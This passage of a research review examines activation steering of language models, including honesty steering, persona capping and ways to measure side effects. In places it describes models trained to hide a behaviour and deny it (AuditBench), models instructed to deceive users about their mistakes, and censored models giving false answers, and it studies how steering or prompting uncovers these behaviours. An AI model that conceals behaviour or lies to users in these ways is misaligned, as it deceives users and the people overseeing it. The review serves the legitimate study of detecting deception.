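The evidence on ambiguous questions is nearly as thin. BBQ, a test of social bias that Yang and colleagues and Siu and colleagues both used, includes questions that can't be answered from the given text, where the right response is that one can't tell. The hallucination tests in *SteeringSafety* include documents that contradict themselves or lack the answer. Bias steering changed hallucination scores by 2.2 points, with losses and gains contributing about equally. These tests check whether a model notices that information is missing, but not whether it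 can explain which missing fact would change its advice.

### Weighing moral considerations

Honesty steering has been tried on everyday moral dilemmas. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) adds a useful control by including arbitrary questions, such as whether to choose blue or red as a favourite colour. Honesty steering should not change these answers, so any change counts against the method. But the model must answer immediately with only "Yes" or "No", so it has no chance to reason through the dilemma first.

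Two-option questions can reveal more if the researcher varies the situation. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how such changes affect the probability that a model breaks a moral rule. A model might be asked whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages, and then asked again with its own family as the hostages. A rise in the probability from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, would suggest that the family tie affected the decision. The paper also uses steering to control this sensitivity, so a steering vector could change how much a consideration influences a model's judgement. Accuracy on dilemmas with one labelled answer might not reveal such a change.

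In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) examined the reasons that models write. They built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They computed each vector from the difference between activations under an instruction to apply that framework and activations under a neutral instruction to decide and give reasons. They then steered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as the models wrote about moral dilemmas. An LLM judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 on how well it applied each framework.

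The usual check is whether the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score. Xu and Sun ask instead whether it does so more than the utilitarian vector does. If K and U are the two scores, and the subscript shows which vector was used, the specificity of the pair is

specificity = ½[(K_K − K_U) + (U_U − U_K)]

For example, suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.10 and the utilitarian score by 0.08, while the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.09. Each vector seems to work when compared with the unsteered model, but the specificity is only 0.01 because both vectors raise each score by nearly the same amount.

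The real vectors behaved much like this. In the main experiment, the two vectors' effects on each score differed by a few hundredths at most, and specificity was reliably below 1/12, the smallest difference that Xu and Sun considered useful. Some pairs of vectors produced the same answer word for word. Prompting separated the frameworks clearly and moved the requested framework's score, relative to the other, by between three-quarters of a point and a full point.

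The reason is that the vectors were mostly alike. Any two vectors can be written as a shared part plus or minus a specific part. For example, (4, 1) and (4, −1) have the shared part (4, 0) and the specific part (0, 1), which makes up 1/17, or about 6%, of each vector's squared length. In the three models, the specific part made up 5% to 8%. The shared part aligned with an instruction to apply some ethical framework without naming one, so most of each vector amounted to a general request for ethical theory.

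Steering can separate some competing targets. Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones, built in the same way, each moved the text towards its own tone. When Xu and Sun steered only along the direction that separates the two ethical frameworks, they achieved a quarter to two-fifths of the effect of prompting before the text deteriorated too much.

Their main comparison uses eight dilemmas, with 24 more for one setting, and the two LLM judges agreed only weakly on the Kantian scores. Still, the result is a reason for caution about claims that steering improves moral reasoning. A vector for one moral outlook may make a model's answers sound more principled in general without adding the considerations that outlook would emphasise. The scores also measure the model's written reasons, not its verdict, so a steered model could talk more about duty and still give the same advice about the care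 home.

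## Whether selective steering avoids the losses

Many of the losses described so far came from methods that steer every token uniformly. Herbster and colleagues argue that this uniformity causes much of the loss, and that steering only the tokens that need correcting can avoid most of it. Steering a token whose activation already looks honest adds little and may disturb other information the activation encodes.

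The argument matters most for qualities that nobody has tested. If a selective method steers no token of a request or its answer, the answer is exactly what the unsteered model would have written. It loses no creativity or judgement, whether or not a benchmark for them exists, but gains from steering can't carry over to it either. How much selective steering preserves on ordinary requests depends on which tokens it actually leaves unsteered.

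### Three ways to steer a token

Herbster and colleagues tested the idea on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. They wrote 50 training scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. One version of the system prompt ends by telling the model to report truthfully, and the other by telling it to deflect. They averaged the activations over each answer, then trained a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers. The classifier gives a unit direction v̂ and a boundary m. A token with activation h has position ρ = h · v̂ along this direction, and it is on the dishonest side if ρ is below m.

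Uniform addition, the usual update, changes every token's activation to h′ = h + αv, regardless of the boundary. The vector v is v̂ multiplied by the distance between the honest and dishonest averages, so a strength of α = 1 moves each activation by that distance.

The target method (Steer-to-Target-Projection) moves only the tokens below the boundary, and moves them all to the same position s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

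The symbols μ⁺ and σ⁺ stand for the mean and standard deviation of the honest answers' positions.

The reflection method (Steer-to-Mirror-Projection) also acts only below the boundary, but moves a token further the more dishonest it looks:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v̂ if ρ < m

With α = 1, a token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it. Suppose the boundary is at 2 and the target at 4, and compare both methods with a uniform addition of 2:

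| Token's position | Uniform addition | Target method | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.9 | 3.9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The selective methods do not move the token at 2.5, while uniform addition moves it as far as the other tokens. The token at 1.9 is barely on the dishonest side. Reflection moves it by only 0.2, but the target method moves it by 2.1.

The settings that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty were much stronger than in this example. They used α = 4 for reflection, which puts a token seven times as far above the boundary as it was below. For the target method they used α = 36, so the target lay 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean. (These are standard deviations of whole-answer averages, which vary less than single tokens do.)

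### Gains in honesty

All three methods made the models more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 77.1% with uniform addition, 81.2% with the target method and 75.5% with reflection. Qwen's rose from 63.2% to between 76.0% and 78.8%. Uniform addition did about as well as the other two methods, so selectivity doesn't explain the gains. Ren and colleagues, who built MASK, had already found that simple interventions on a model's representations could raise the score.

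Herbster and colleagues also used 112 test scenarios of their own, in which a model that leaves out its mistake counts as dishonest, so evasion doesn't raise its score. Llama scored 24 out of 100 with the dishonest system prompt and no steering, between 62 and 77 with that prompt and steering, and 93 with the honest prompt and no steering. When the researchers steered only the generated tokens and not the prompt, the scores under the dishonest prompt fell to between 38 and 42. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from weakening the dishonest instruction as the model reads it. Weakening such instructions is useful for defending against malicious prompts, but these results are weaker evidence that steering would make a model more honest when nobody has told it to lie.

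Three further experiments used the same honesty vector on Llama in other settings. In the first, language models played Among Us, a game in which two impostors must deceive the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with the target method and to 80% with reflection. Herbster and colleagues left uniform addition out of this test because a less capable impostor might play badly without being more honest. The same objection applies to the target method, which also made Llama less capable on ordinary tasks, so the reflection result is better evidence that steering made the impostors more honest.

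However, this result is a loss for someone who wanted a convincing impostor, and it adds to the worry about fiction with characters who lie. The selective methods did not preserve the role, because lying triggers them.

The second experiment used AuditBench, a set of models that researchers had trained to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. An investigating AI agent with access to the steering tool found the behaviour in 83% to 91% of cases, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. Side effects such as worse writing matter less here, because an auditor only needs the steered model to reveal the hidden behaviour.

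The third experiment is one of the few in this literature that can show transfer. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it misbehave on unrelated questions too, then steered it with the honesty vector from the original model:

| Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty (%) | Misaligned answers (%) | Mean alignment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 0.0 | 98.7 |
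| After harmful fine-tuning | 46.2 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Then steered, target method | 79.4 | 24.2 | 60.9 |
| Then steered, reflection | 74.6 | 20.8 | 60.6 |

Honesty rose well above its original level, while the alignment score recovered less than a third of what it had lost. The honesty vector therefore improved behaviour it wasn't built for, but much less than it improved honesty. The alignment gain also only partly repaired a damaged model, which is easier than improving an undamaged one.

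### Losses on ordinary requests

The table shows the gains on Llama alongside two capability checks, all measured at the settings chosen for honesty. AlpacaEval win rates are against the unsteered model.

| Method | MASK honesty (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 53.6 | 82.2 | 50 |
| Uniform addition | 77.1 | about 69 | about 9 |
| Target method | 81.2 | 65.8 | about 9 |
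| Reflection | 75.5 | 78.9 | about 42 |

Uniform addition was very damaging, as the argument for selective steering implies. The target method is selective, but it still lost 16 points on MMLU, and the judge preferred the unsteered model's answers about nine times out of ten.

The reason is that in Llama the activations for ordinary text lay near the boundary or on the dishonest side. The classifier had learned from answers that either admitted or concealed a mistake, and ordinary text, such as an explanation of photosynthesis, does neither. The target method therefore moved many tokens of ordinary answers all the way to the target, like the token at 1.9 in the example, while reflection moved tokens close to the boundary only a little. In Qwen, the same target method changed MMLU accuracy by at most about 0.6 points for honesty, which supports this explanation because only the model differed.

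Reflection did well, but it still caused some losses. Its MMLU loss of 3.3 points would exceed the 3-point budget that Raj used, and its win rate was still below 50%. It also recovered the least honesty in the researchers' own scenarios, at 62 compared with 77 for the target method. Its losses may be small partly because it steers less.

The 90% coherence rule for choosing settings did not detect any of these losses. The target method passed with a score of 87 against a baseline of 95, but Herbster and colleagues measured coherence on the honesty scenarios, which are a poor guide to how a model answers ordinary requests.

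The case for selectivity is stronger for other traits. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion, reflection raised the compassion score from 25 to 71 (81 with a compassionate prompt) and left MMLU accuracy at 82.1%. They then tested the methods on toxicity, which they hadn't used during development. All three methods stopped most of the insults requested in a hostile system prompt. At the strength needed to stop them, uniform addition won only 6% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while reflection stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength tested. The researchers scored toxicity and AlpacaEval at slightly different layers, but the gap in win rates is too large for that to matter much.

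Unlike most steering studies, this one continues conversations past the first answer. One copy of the model played the user and a steered copy replied, for five turns about a concealed failure or ten turns with a distressed user. The gains in honesty and compassion lasted, but with uniform addition the model increasingly repeated itself. In the compassion conversations, the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%. Reflection caused the least repetition. In the honesty conversations, the model steered with reflection repeated sentences about as much as the unsteered model with an honest prompt.

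These tests come closer than most to measuring creativity, but they don't measure it. A model can avoid repeating itself within one conversation and still give fifty users the same story. Reflection kept MT-Bench scores close to normal, but those scores don't separate creativity from other qualities. No test in the study requires the model to weigh conflicting considerations.

### Capping drift from the assistant persona

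Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues developed, is gentler than either selective method. If a is the Assistant Axis, pointing towards the model's default persona, and τ is the threshold, the update is

h′ = h − min(h · a − τ, 0) a

With a threshold of 2, a token at 1 moves to 2 and a token at 2.5 stays there. The update never moves a token past the threshold, so a token slightly below it changes only slightly. The same update has to run at several neighbouring layers to have a useful effect. Lu and colleagues used 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

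They set the threshold using 912,000 answers in which the models either played a character or behaved normally. The best trade-off came from the 25th percentile of positions along the axis, which is also roughly where the average default answer lies. They then tested the capped models on 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a dangerous persona, and on samples from four capability tests:

- IFEval, 541 problems on following explicit instructions
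- MMLU Pro, 1,400 questions of general knowledge
- GSM8K, 1,000 mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench, 171 questions on emotional intelligence

Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on these four tests. GSM8K is important here because Raj found large losses on it with ordinary steering, and Lu and colleagues used a sample about fifteen times larger than Raj's. They added EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken "soft skills", and it is the closest of the four to a test of judgement. None of the tests covers creative writing, where a request for a distinctive voice could trigger the cap.

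However, they chose the layers and threshold partly by the total change across these same four tests. A gain on one test could therefore offset a loss on another, and the chosen setting may look slightly better on these tests than it would on new questions.

Some of their example conversations concern judgement. In one, a user became convinced that they had awakened a conscious AI and mentioned that relatives were worried. Unsteered Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." When the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping, the model hedged and encouraged healthier behaviour. In another, capped Llama recognised a suicidal remark that the unsteered model had endorsed. Capping improved how the models handled these delicate situations, which few benchmarks measure, but these are a handful of chosen cases. Lu and colleagues say such effects need wider evaluation, for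 example by having LLM judges compare steered and unsteered answers.

### Leaving ordinary prompts alone

Another approach, conditional steering, steers the model only when the request as a whole meets some condition, such as resembling a harmful request. A model steered towards refusal in this way should still explain how to kill a Python process, provided that the condition separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

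*AlphaSteer* (2025) builds the condition into the steering itself. Instead of adding a fixed vector, the method multiplies the activation by a learned matrix Δ and adds the result:

h′ = h + Δh

Training constrains Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, suppose the second number is 0 for harmless prompts, as in (3, 0), and 1 for harmful ones, as in (3, 1). A matrix that multiplies r by the second number leaves the harmless activations unchanged and adds r to the harmful ones. But an unusual harmless prompt at (3, 0.4) still receives 40% of the push towards refusal.

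A crime writer's question about poisons could easily be such a prompt. The protection covers requests that resemble the harmless sample, so its effect on fiction depends on whether that sample included dark fiction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which sets the steering strength separately for each token, reports a better trade-off with MMLU accuracy than AlphaSteer in all three models tested. AlphaSteer's losses were especially large in Qwen 2.5 7B. Evidently, answers can change even when activations look almost unchanged, and MMLU would reveal only some of the differences.

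### Keeping attention on the right words

Selective methods control when steering is applied, whereas in *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik change what the steering vector does once it is applied. They study steering inside the attention mechanism, which sets how much each earlier token influences the current one. The current token has a query, q, and each earlier token j has a key, kⱼ, both of which are lists of d numbers. The model scores each earlier token by q · kⱼ / √d, then turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1.

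Adding a vector λr to the query, where λ is the steering strength, changes the gap between the scores of two tokens a and b by

λ r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d

Suppose that in a word problem about pizza, the price's attention score is 2 points higher than an irrelevant word's. If these were the only two tokens, the price would get 88% of the attention, but only 62% if steering narrowed the gap to 0.5. Something like this happened when the researchers steered Llama 3.1 8B towards seeking power. Given a GSM8K problem that stated the price of a pizza, the steered model answered that the price was missing. The same mechanism may have contributed to the mathematics losses Raj found, although Raj steered the main activations, which affects much more than attention.

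One remedy is to remove every part of the vector that changes relative attention scores, which is close to what AlphaSteer does with harmless activations. Removing these parts protected the model's abilities but made the steering nearly useless, because the steering worked by redirecting attention. Removing directions that accounted for only 20% of the variation in the keys was enough to lose most of the effect on truthfulness.

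Luo and colleagues therefore remove less. On ordinary tasks, a small set of tokens, typically fewer than 30 out of about 250, receives 80% of the attention. The researchers collect the differences between the keys of these tokens and the keys of the rest, find the main directions U in which the differences lie, and subtract the part of the steering vector along them:

r̃ = r − UUᵀr

With the correction, steering can still shift attention among the important tokens, but it moves less attention from important tokens to unimportant ones. The correction applies to the 20% of attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) where the risk is greatest.

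The table compares this method, key-orthogonal projection, with others on Llama 3.1 8B. CAST is a form of conditional steering, and SADI builds a different vector for each input. The capability scores are averages over four steering targets: truthfulness, corrigibility, power-seeking and wealth-seeking.

| Method | Truthful and informative (%) | Instruction following (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | GSM8K (%) |
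|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 46.1 | 26.2 | 66.3 | 75.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.5 | 25.0 | 14.0 |
| Query steering, uncorrected | 66.1 | 11.5 | 34.2 | 22.5 |
| CAST | 58.2 | 18.2 | 40.5 | 41.8 |
| SADI | 75.9 | 15.5 | 48.8 | 58.6 |
| Key-orthogonal projection | 65.9 | 25.0 | 65.0 | 66.6 |

The correction kept almost all of the truthfulness gain from query steering and recovered most of the lost ability. Conditional steering did not prevent large losses. The GSM8K score fell by 33 points under CAST, so CAST's condition must have triggered steering on many of the mathematics problems.

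The comparison makes ordinary steering look worse than it has to be. Luo and colleagues chose each strength to maximise the target behaviour, regardless of side effects, and applied contrastive activation addition at every layer, whereas Panickssery and colleagues applied it at only one. Even so, key-orthogonal projection lost 8.6 points on GSM8K, close to the 10-point average loss in Raj's study. The average over all the capability tests fell by only about 4 points, which makes the GSM8K loss easy to overlook.

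The method also helped with long documents. Luo and colleagues steered the model to put its answer in quotation marks while it looked for a fact hidden in a 16,000-token text. The unsteered model found the fact 97.8% of the time. Uncorrected query steering cut this to 72.6%, and the correction raised it to 88.2%.

All of these tests have right answers that depend on a few words in the prompt, the case the correction is designed for. The correction needs a sample of ordinary tasks to determine which attention to protect. Samples from a single domain worked about as well as a mixture, so it may also work on tasks outside the sample. But a short story or a moral dilemma may depend on small amounts of attention spread over many words, and the correction doesn't prevent steering from rearranging attention among them.

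### The case for prompting and fine-tuning instead

Even if selective steering causes little harm, a developer might get more honesty by other means. SteerScope found prompting hard to beat for expressing a concept, and there is similar evidence for honesty. In November 2025, Rowan Wang, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published a comparison on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* of ways to get the truth from models that lie. Prompting and fine-tuning did better than steering, which had only a weak effect. According to a summary of the work, *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised honesty from 27% to 65% across five kinds of test.

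Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, found a similar result with models that nobody had trained to lie for an experiment. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects that Chinese developers train their models to censor, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models usually gave false answers but sometimes gave correct ones, so they evidently had the knowledge. The most reliable remedies were showing the model examples of truthful answers, having it continue plain text without the usual chat format, and fine-tuning it on general honesty data. Steering was not among them. The scoring rewarded completeness as well as accuracy, so a model could not do well by becoming evasive.

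Herbster and colleagues reply that earlier steering vectors came from poor training examples and that researchers often steered at the wrong layer. They cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% for Rowan Wang and colleagues' steering. Their steering also uncovered hidden behaviour in at least 83% of cases on AuditBench. The benchmark's own honesty-steering tool did so in only 35% to 39% of cases on the same models, slightly less than no steering at all. Since uniform addition also did well on MASK, a better vector probably explains more of the gain in honesty than selectivity does.

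The reply makes a persuasive case that steering can work, but a weaker one that it is the better choice. The 60% comes from the target method, which made Llama's ordinary answers much worse. Reflection cut dishonesty by 47%. Layer choice also can't easily explain the results on censored models, because Casademunt and colleagues tried steering halfway through their models, where Herbster and colleagues found the best layer in a related Qwen model. On MASK, Herbster and colleagues compared steering only with no steering, so their results don't show whether it does better than fine-tuning or an instruction to be honest.

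Fine-tuning also has side effects. Luo and colleagues' comparison on Llama 3.1 8B included LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. LoRA raised the share of truthful and informative answers to 55.4%, less than key-orthogonal projection did, and lowered GSM8K accuracy from 75.2% to 29.0%. A larger and more varied training set might have done less damage, although in their experiments adding more examples of the target behaviour made the losses worse. Prompting does not modify the model and usually does the least damage, but it offers little protection when someone else writes the system prompt, which is the case Herbster and colleagues had in mind.

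## How to measure the subtler effects of steering

Few tests of selective steering measure creativity or the ability to weigh a hard question, so it is unclear whether steering harms either. To find out, a researcher needs scores that track those qualities and enough data to rule out a loss that users would care about.

### Whether a score tracks the quality

Construct validity is how well a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers use questionnaires to measure personality traits they can't observe directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as definitions of harmlessness often are. Only 53% included any evidence that the test measured the intended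 quality, and only 16% included uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

Bean and colleagues recommend splitting a broad quality into parts and scoring each one. For creativity, this would mean separate scores for originality, usefulness and variety across answers. They also recommend controlling for unrelated factors that affect the score. Checks on text quality are a poor substitute for either step. *Where to Steer* (2026), for example, uses GPT-5.5 to rate steered text for fluency, repetition and coherence, but bad advice can score well on all three.

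A test that agrees with human rankings of different models, as AlpacaEval does, may still miss damage from steering. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor behind models' scores on many benchmarks largely reflected model size, which steering doesn't change.

A more direct way to check a test is to make good responses worse on purpose. A researcher could delete the warning signs from advice about a child's fever, or give a good story a clichéd ending, and see whether the original scores higher. If it doesn't, an unchanged score for the steered model is weak evidence that steering did no harm.

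Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, planned to use MMLU to measure how much ability compressed models lost when steered, but found that their setup could hide the loss. They steered only the last token, and the model answers an MMLU question in a single step, so accuracy stayed flat at every steering strength. When they steered all tokens as a check, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to written GSM8K solutions, then discovered that their software was misreading some correct answers. Fixing the software changed the marks of 1,644 answers.

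### Choosing the comparisons

The researcher should choose the steering settings on one set of prompts and test them unchanged on another. In Raj's study, the average behavioural gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125), but many of the settings exceeded their capability-loss limits on the new questions. If a setting fails the test, the researcher has to report the failure, because choosing another setting after seeing the result turns the test into more tuning.

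Comparing a steered model with a prompted one is as important as comparing it with the unsteered model, since a developer could prompt for the same behaviour instead. The comparison with a prompt is fair only when both methods change the behaviour equally. Bhandari and Wade compare lost ability under that condition, while *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares how strongly a trait appears at equal coherence.

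Steering with random vectors shows how much of a change comes from disturbing the model at all. In *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026), several of the vectors chosen to steer models that read chest X-rays moved the score no further than 20 random vectors did.

Matching the random vectors by length is not enough, because two vectors of equal length can disturb the output by very different amounts. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) adjusted each vector's strength on neutral prompts until the steered model's predictions had an average KL divergence of about 0.1 from the unsteered model's. Random vectors in Qwen3-14B then had on average 26.5% of the effect of an anti-sycophancy vector on a two-choice score. Raj also matched random vectors by KL divergence but found that their average effect was close to zero. Researchers therefore have to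 measure the effect of random vectors in each new setting.

A stricter control uses the same example pairs but randomly chooses which member of each pair counts as positive. In SteerCheck, 4 of 320 such vectors beat the real one, more than the preset threshold allowed. But swapping labels doesn't always remove the behaviour from the vector. Suppose three pairs each differ by (2, 0). Swapping one pair reduces the average difference to (0.67, 0), and rescaling it to the original length gives (2, 0) again. About a quarter of the shuffled vectors in SteerCheck had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. A study that uses this control should report these similarities.

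Random-vector controls help identify the cause of a side effect. If an honesty vector and equally disruptive random vectors make stories worse by the same amount, a gentler method might avoid the loss. If only the honesty vector makes them worse, its direction is the more likely cause. Users get worse stories in both cases, so measuring whether steering preserved quality still requires a comparison with the unsteered model.

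The prompts should also include cases where the target behaviour would be wrong. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who had the fact wrong and one from a user who had it right. They tested two models with two scoring methods. Anti-sycophancy steering raised the score on the mistaken users' prompts in all four combinations, but it kept the score on the correct users' prompts within the allowed loss in only one. In the other three, the model may simply have become more inclined to contradict people. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) adds prompts that give the model nothing to refuse or dispute, such as a request for a short resignation letter.

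### Collecting and judging the answers

The researcher should sample several answers to each prompt, since a single answer reveals nothing about variety. But answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they carry less information than answers to separate prompts. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of r between their scores,

effective number = total / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For example, 200 prompts with four answers each give 800 answers. If r is 0.3, these are worth only about 420 independent ones.

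People should compare steered and unsteered answers in random order, without knowing which is which. They should answer a separate question for each quality, such as which story is more original and which is better written.

An LLM judge is cheaper, but the researcher has to check it against people first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the better ones agreed with people about 85% of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.48. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

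κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Random guessing would give a kappa of 0. Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap between the two figures, because if "A", "B" and "tie" were equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called a tie, so the judges probably handled ties badly. This matters for steering because a vector that does little harm will produce many near-ties.

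A judge that gives consistent verdicts isn't necessarily fair either. In the same tests, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts when it judged the pairs again, but the rate at which it picked the answer in one position differed from 50% by 19 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders reveals this bias.

Formatting can influence judges more than the position of the answers does. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four judges preferred markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human raters. A steering vector that only made a model use fewer bullet points could therefore lower the model's win rate.

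Studies disagree on whether LLM judges prefer longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any judge, including Llama 3.3 70B. Soumik found that the same model strongly preferred longer answers (+0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones (−0.12). The results probably differ because Soumik made the longer answers by padding the shorter ones, whereas the MT-Bench answers in Norman and colleagues' study also differed in quality, which can hide a preference for length. The safest check is to pad some of the steering study's own answers and see whether the judge's verdicts change.

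Luo and colleagues' results show that the choice of judge can matter a lot. Three people agreed in every case on whether an answer stated the correct fact. The LLM judge scored only 0.56 against their labels on F1, a measure of labelling accuracy with a maximum of 1, which was below the 0.80 the researchers had required. According to the human raters, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, with no meaningful loss when the user was right. The raters found no clear gain for Qwen3-14B, even though it was the model that had passed the earlier test, which scored given answer choices. The written answers covered only 64 facts and were limited to 64 tokens, so they are weak evidence about longer advice.

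### Long conversations and a range of strengths

A single-answer test can miss steering failures that appear later in a conversation. *Model vs. User* (2026) reports that prompted models stayed fluent but could drift back towards their usual values, while steered models held the intended values better but sometimes collapsed into repetition. Averages over a conversation can hide both failures, so each stage needs its own score.

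In a 20-turn test of Qwen3-8B, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the target concept. The share fell from 36% to 10% with contrastive activation addition and from 91% to 71% with a system prompt. The researchers chose the steering strength based on first replies, so a weaker setting might have lasted longer. The position of the prompt also matters. *DIAL* (2026) reports that a concept requested only in the user's first message faded to about the unsteered level by the tenth turn, so a fair comparison should use a system prompt or repeat the instruction.

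The study should also report results at several strengths, because performance can collapse suddenly. When Bhandari and Wade steered four models towards shorter reasoning, the output shrank by at most 12% to 30%, depending on the model, before the models abruptly began to return nothing. Mistral worked cleanly only between −4 and +4, and the next strength tested on either side caused failures, so a result at +4 alone would have made the steering look safe. The study should count both empty and endless answers as failures.

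### Ruling out a loss

A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small, so *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a non-inferiority test instead. As with Raj's budgets, the researcher sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, before collecting data. Steering passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss falls below that margin.

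Medical researchers use this test when a new treatment is cheaper or gentler than the old one. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The researchers would accept the lighter treatment if the 90% interval for the difference in bad outcomes stayed entirely below 8 percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the lighter treatment passed.

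For steering, suppose that people compare steered and unsteered answers, and that a win rate of 45% is the lowest acceptable result. The margin is then 5 points below an even 50%. The researcher wants at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true win rate is 45%, and an 80% chance of passing one that is unharmed. The number of independent comparisons needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 620

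The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. AlpacaEval's 805 instructions are enough for this margin. MT-Bench's 80 questions could rule out only falls of about 14 points or more. Because the margin is squared in the formula, a 3-point margin needs about 1,700 comparisons.

The calculation is different when both versions of a model answer the same right-or-wrong questions. Suppose there are 1,500 questions and steering changes whether the answer is correct on 8% of them, with 60 going from right to wrong and 60 from wrong to right. Accuracy hasn't changed, but the standard error is

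√(0.08 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0073

or 0.73 points. The 95% interval runs from −1.43 to +1.43, so this unharmed model fails a 1-point budget. To pass, it would have to be lucky enough to score at least 0.43 points higher with steering, which would happen about 28% of the time. If it had to pass three such benchmarks and the results were independent, its chance would be about 2%. With a 3-point budget, the chance would be about 95%.

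This is one reason to be careful with the low pass rate Raj found under the 1-point budget. The mildest settings had pass rates above 2%, perhaps because they changed fewer than 8% of answers. In this example, testing a 1-point budget with 80% power would take about 6,300 questions.

Bhandari and Wade use three verdicts, "Equivalent", "Meaningfully Worse" and "Inconclusive", so that a lack of data in a small study isn't mistaken for evidence of safety. They compared the performance loss from steering in compressed and uncompressed models, with an equivalence margin of 3 points. They calculated that a single comparison with 200 problems had almost no chance of demonstrating equivalence, and all six comparisons for individual models were inconclusive. When they pooled three models, the difference for 8-bit compression was −1.0 points, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to +0.7, which met their criterion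 for equivalence.

A statistically significant loss can also be small enough to accept. *NOLLI* (2026) compares models' scores on English and Korean puzzles. Four models had clear differences between the languages, but none exceeded 4.8 points, well within the 10-point margin.

### Objections to this kind of test

If each takes five minutes, the 620 human comparisons needed to measure one quality at one setting take about 52 hours. A researcher can reduce this time by using a validated LLM judge to explore different steering strengths and human raters only for the frozen setting. The human work is easier to justify for a model that many people will use than for an early experiment.

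People also disagree about quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that raters agreed much more on matters such as whether a story was complete than on its genre, tone and style. When the test is whether steering preserved quality, random verdicts make steering look safer than it is because they pull the win rate toward 50%. If attentive raters would choose the steered story 40% of the time, but half of all verdicts are guesses, the observed win rate will be 45%. Planted flaws help here too, because if raters can't spot them, their verdicts aren't good evidence that steering preserved quality.

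*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats the level of agreement among people as the practical upper limit on an LLM judge's agreement with them. A judge can exceed that limit when it is compared with people's average rating, because averaging removes some individual noise. The judge in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) did so, but its correlation with the average was only 0.42 for helpfulness, compared with 0.56 for how technical an answer was. Disagreement can also reflect real differences in taste, so a study of fiction should report how the votes split as well as the average.

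The choice of margin is partly a value judgement, since a 5-point loss might be tolerable for birthday poems but not for medical advice. *Non-Inferiority and Equivalence Tests in A Sequential Multiple-Assignment Randomized Trial (SMART)* (2017) calls this choice the most critical and challenging step. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) uses 2 points for accuracy but recommends a smaller margin where mistakes are serious.

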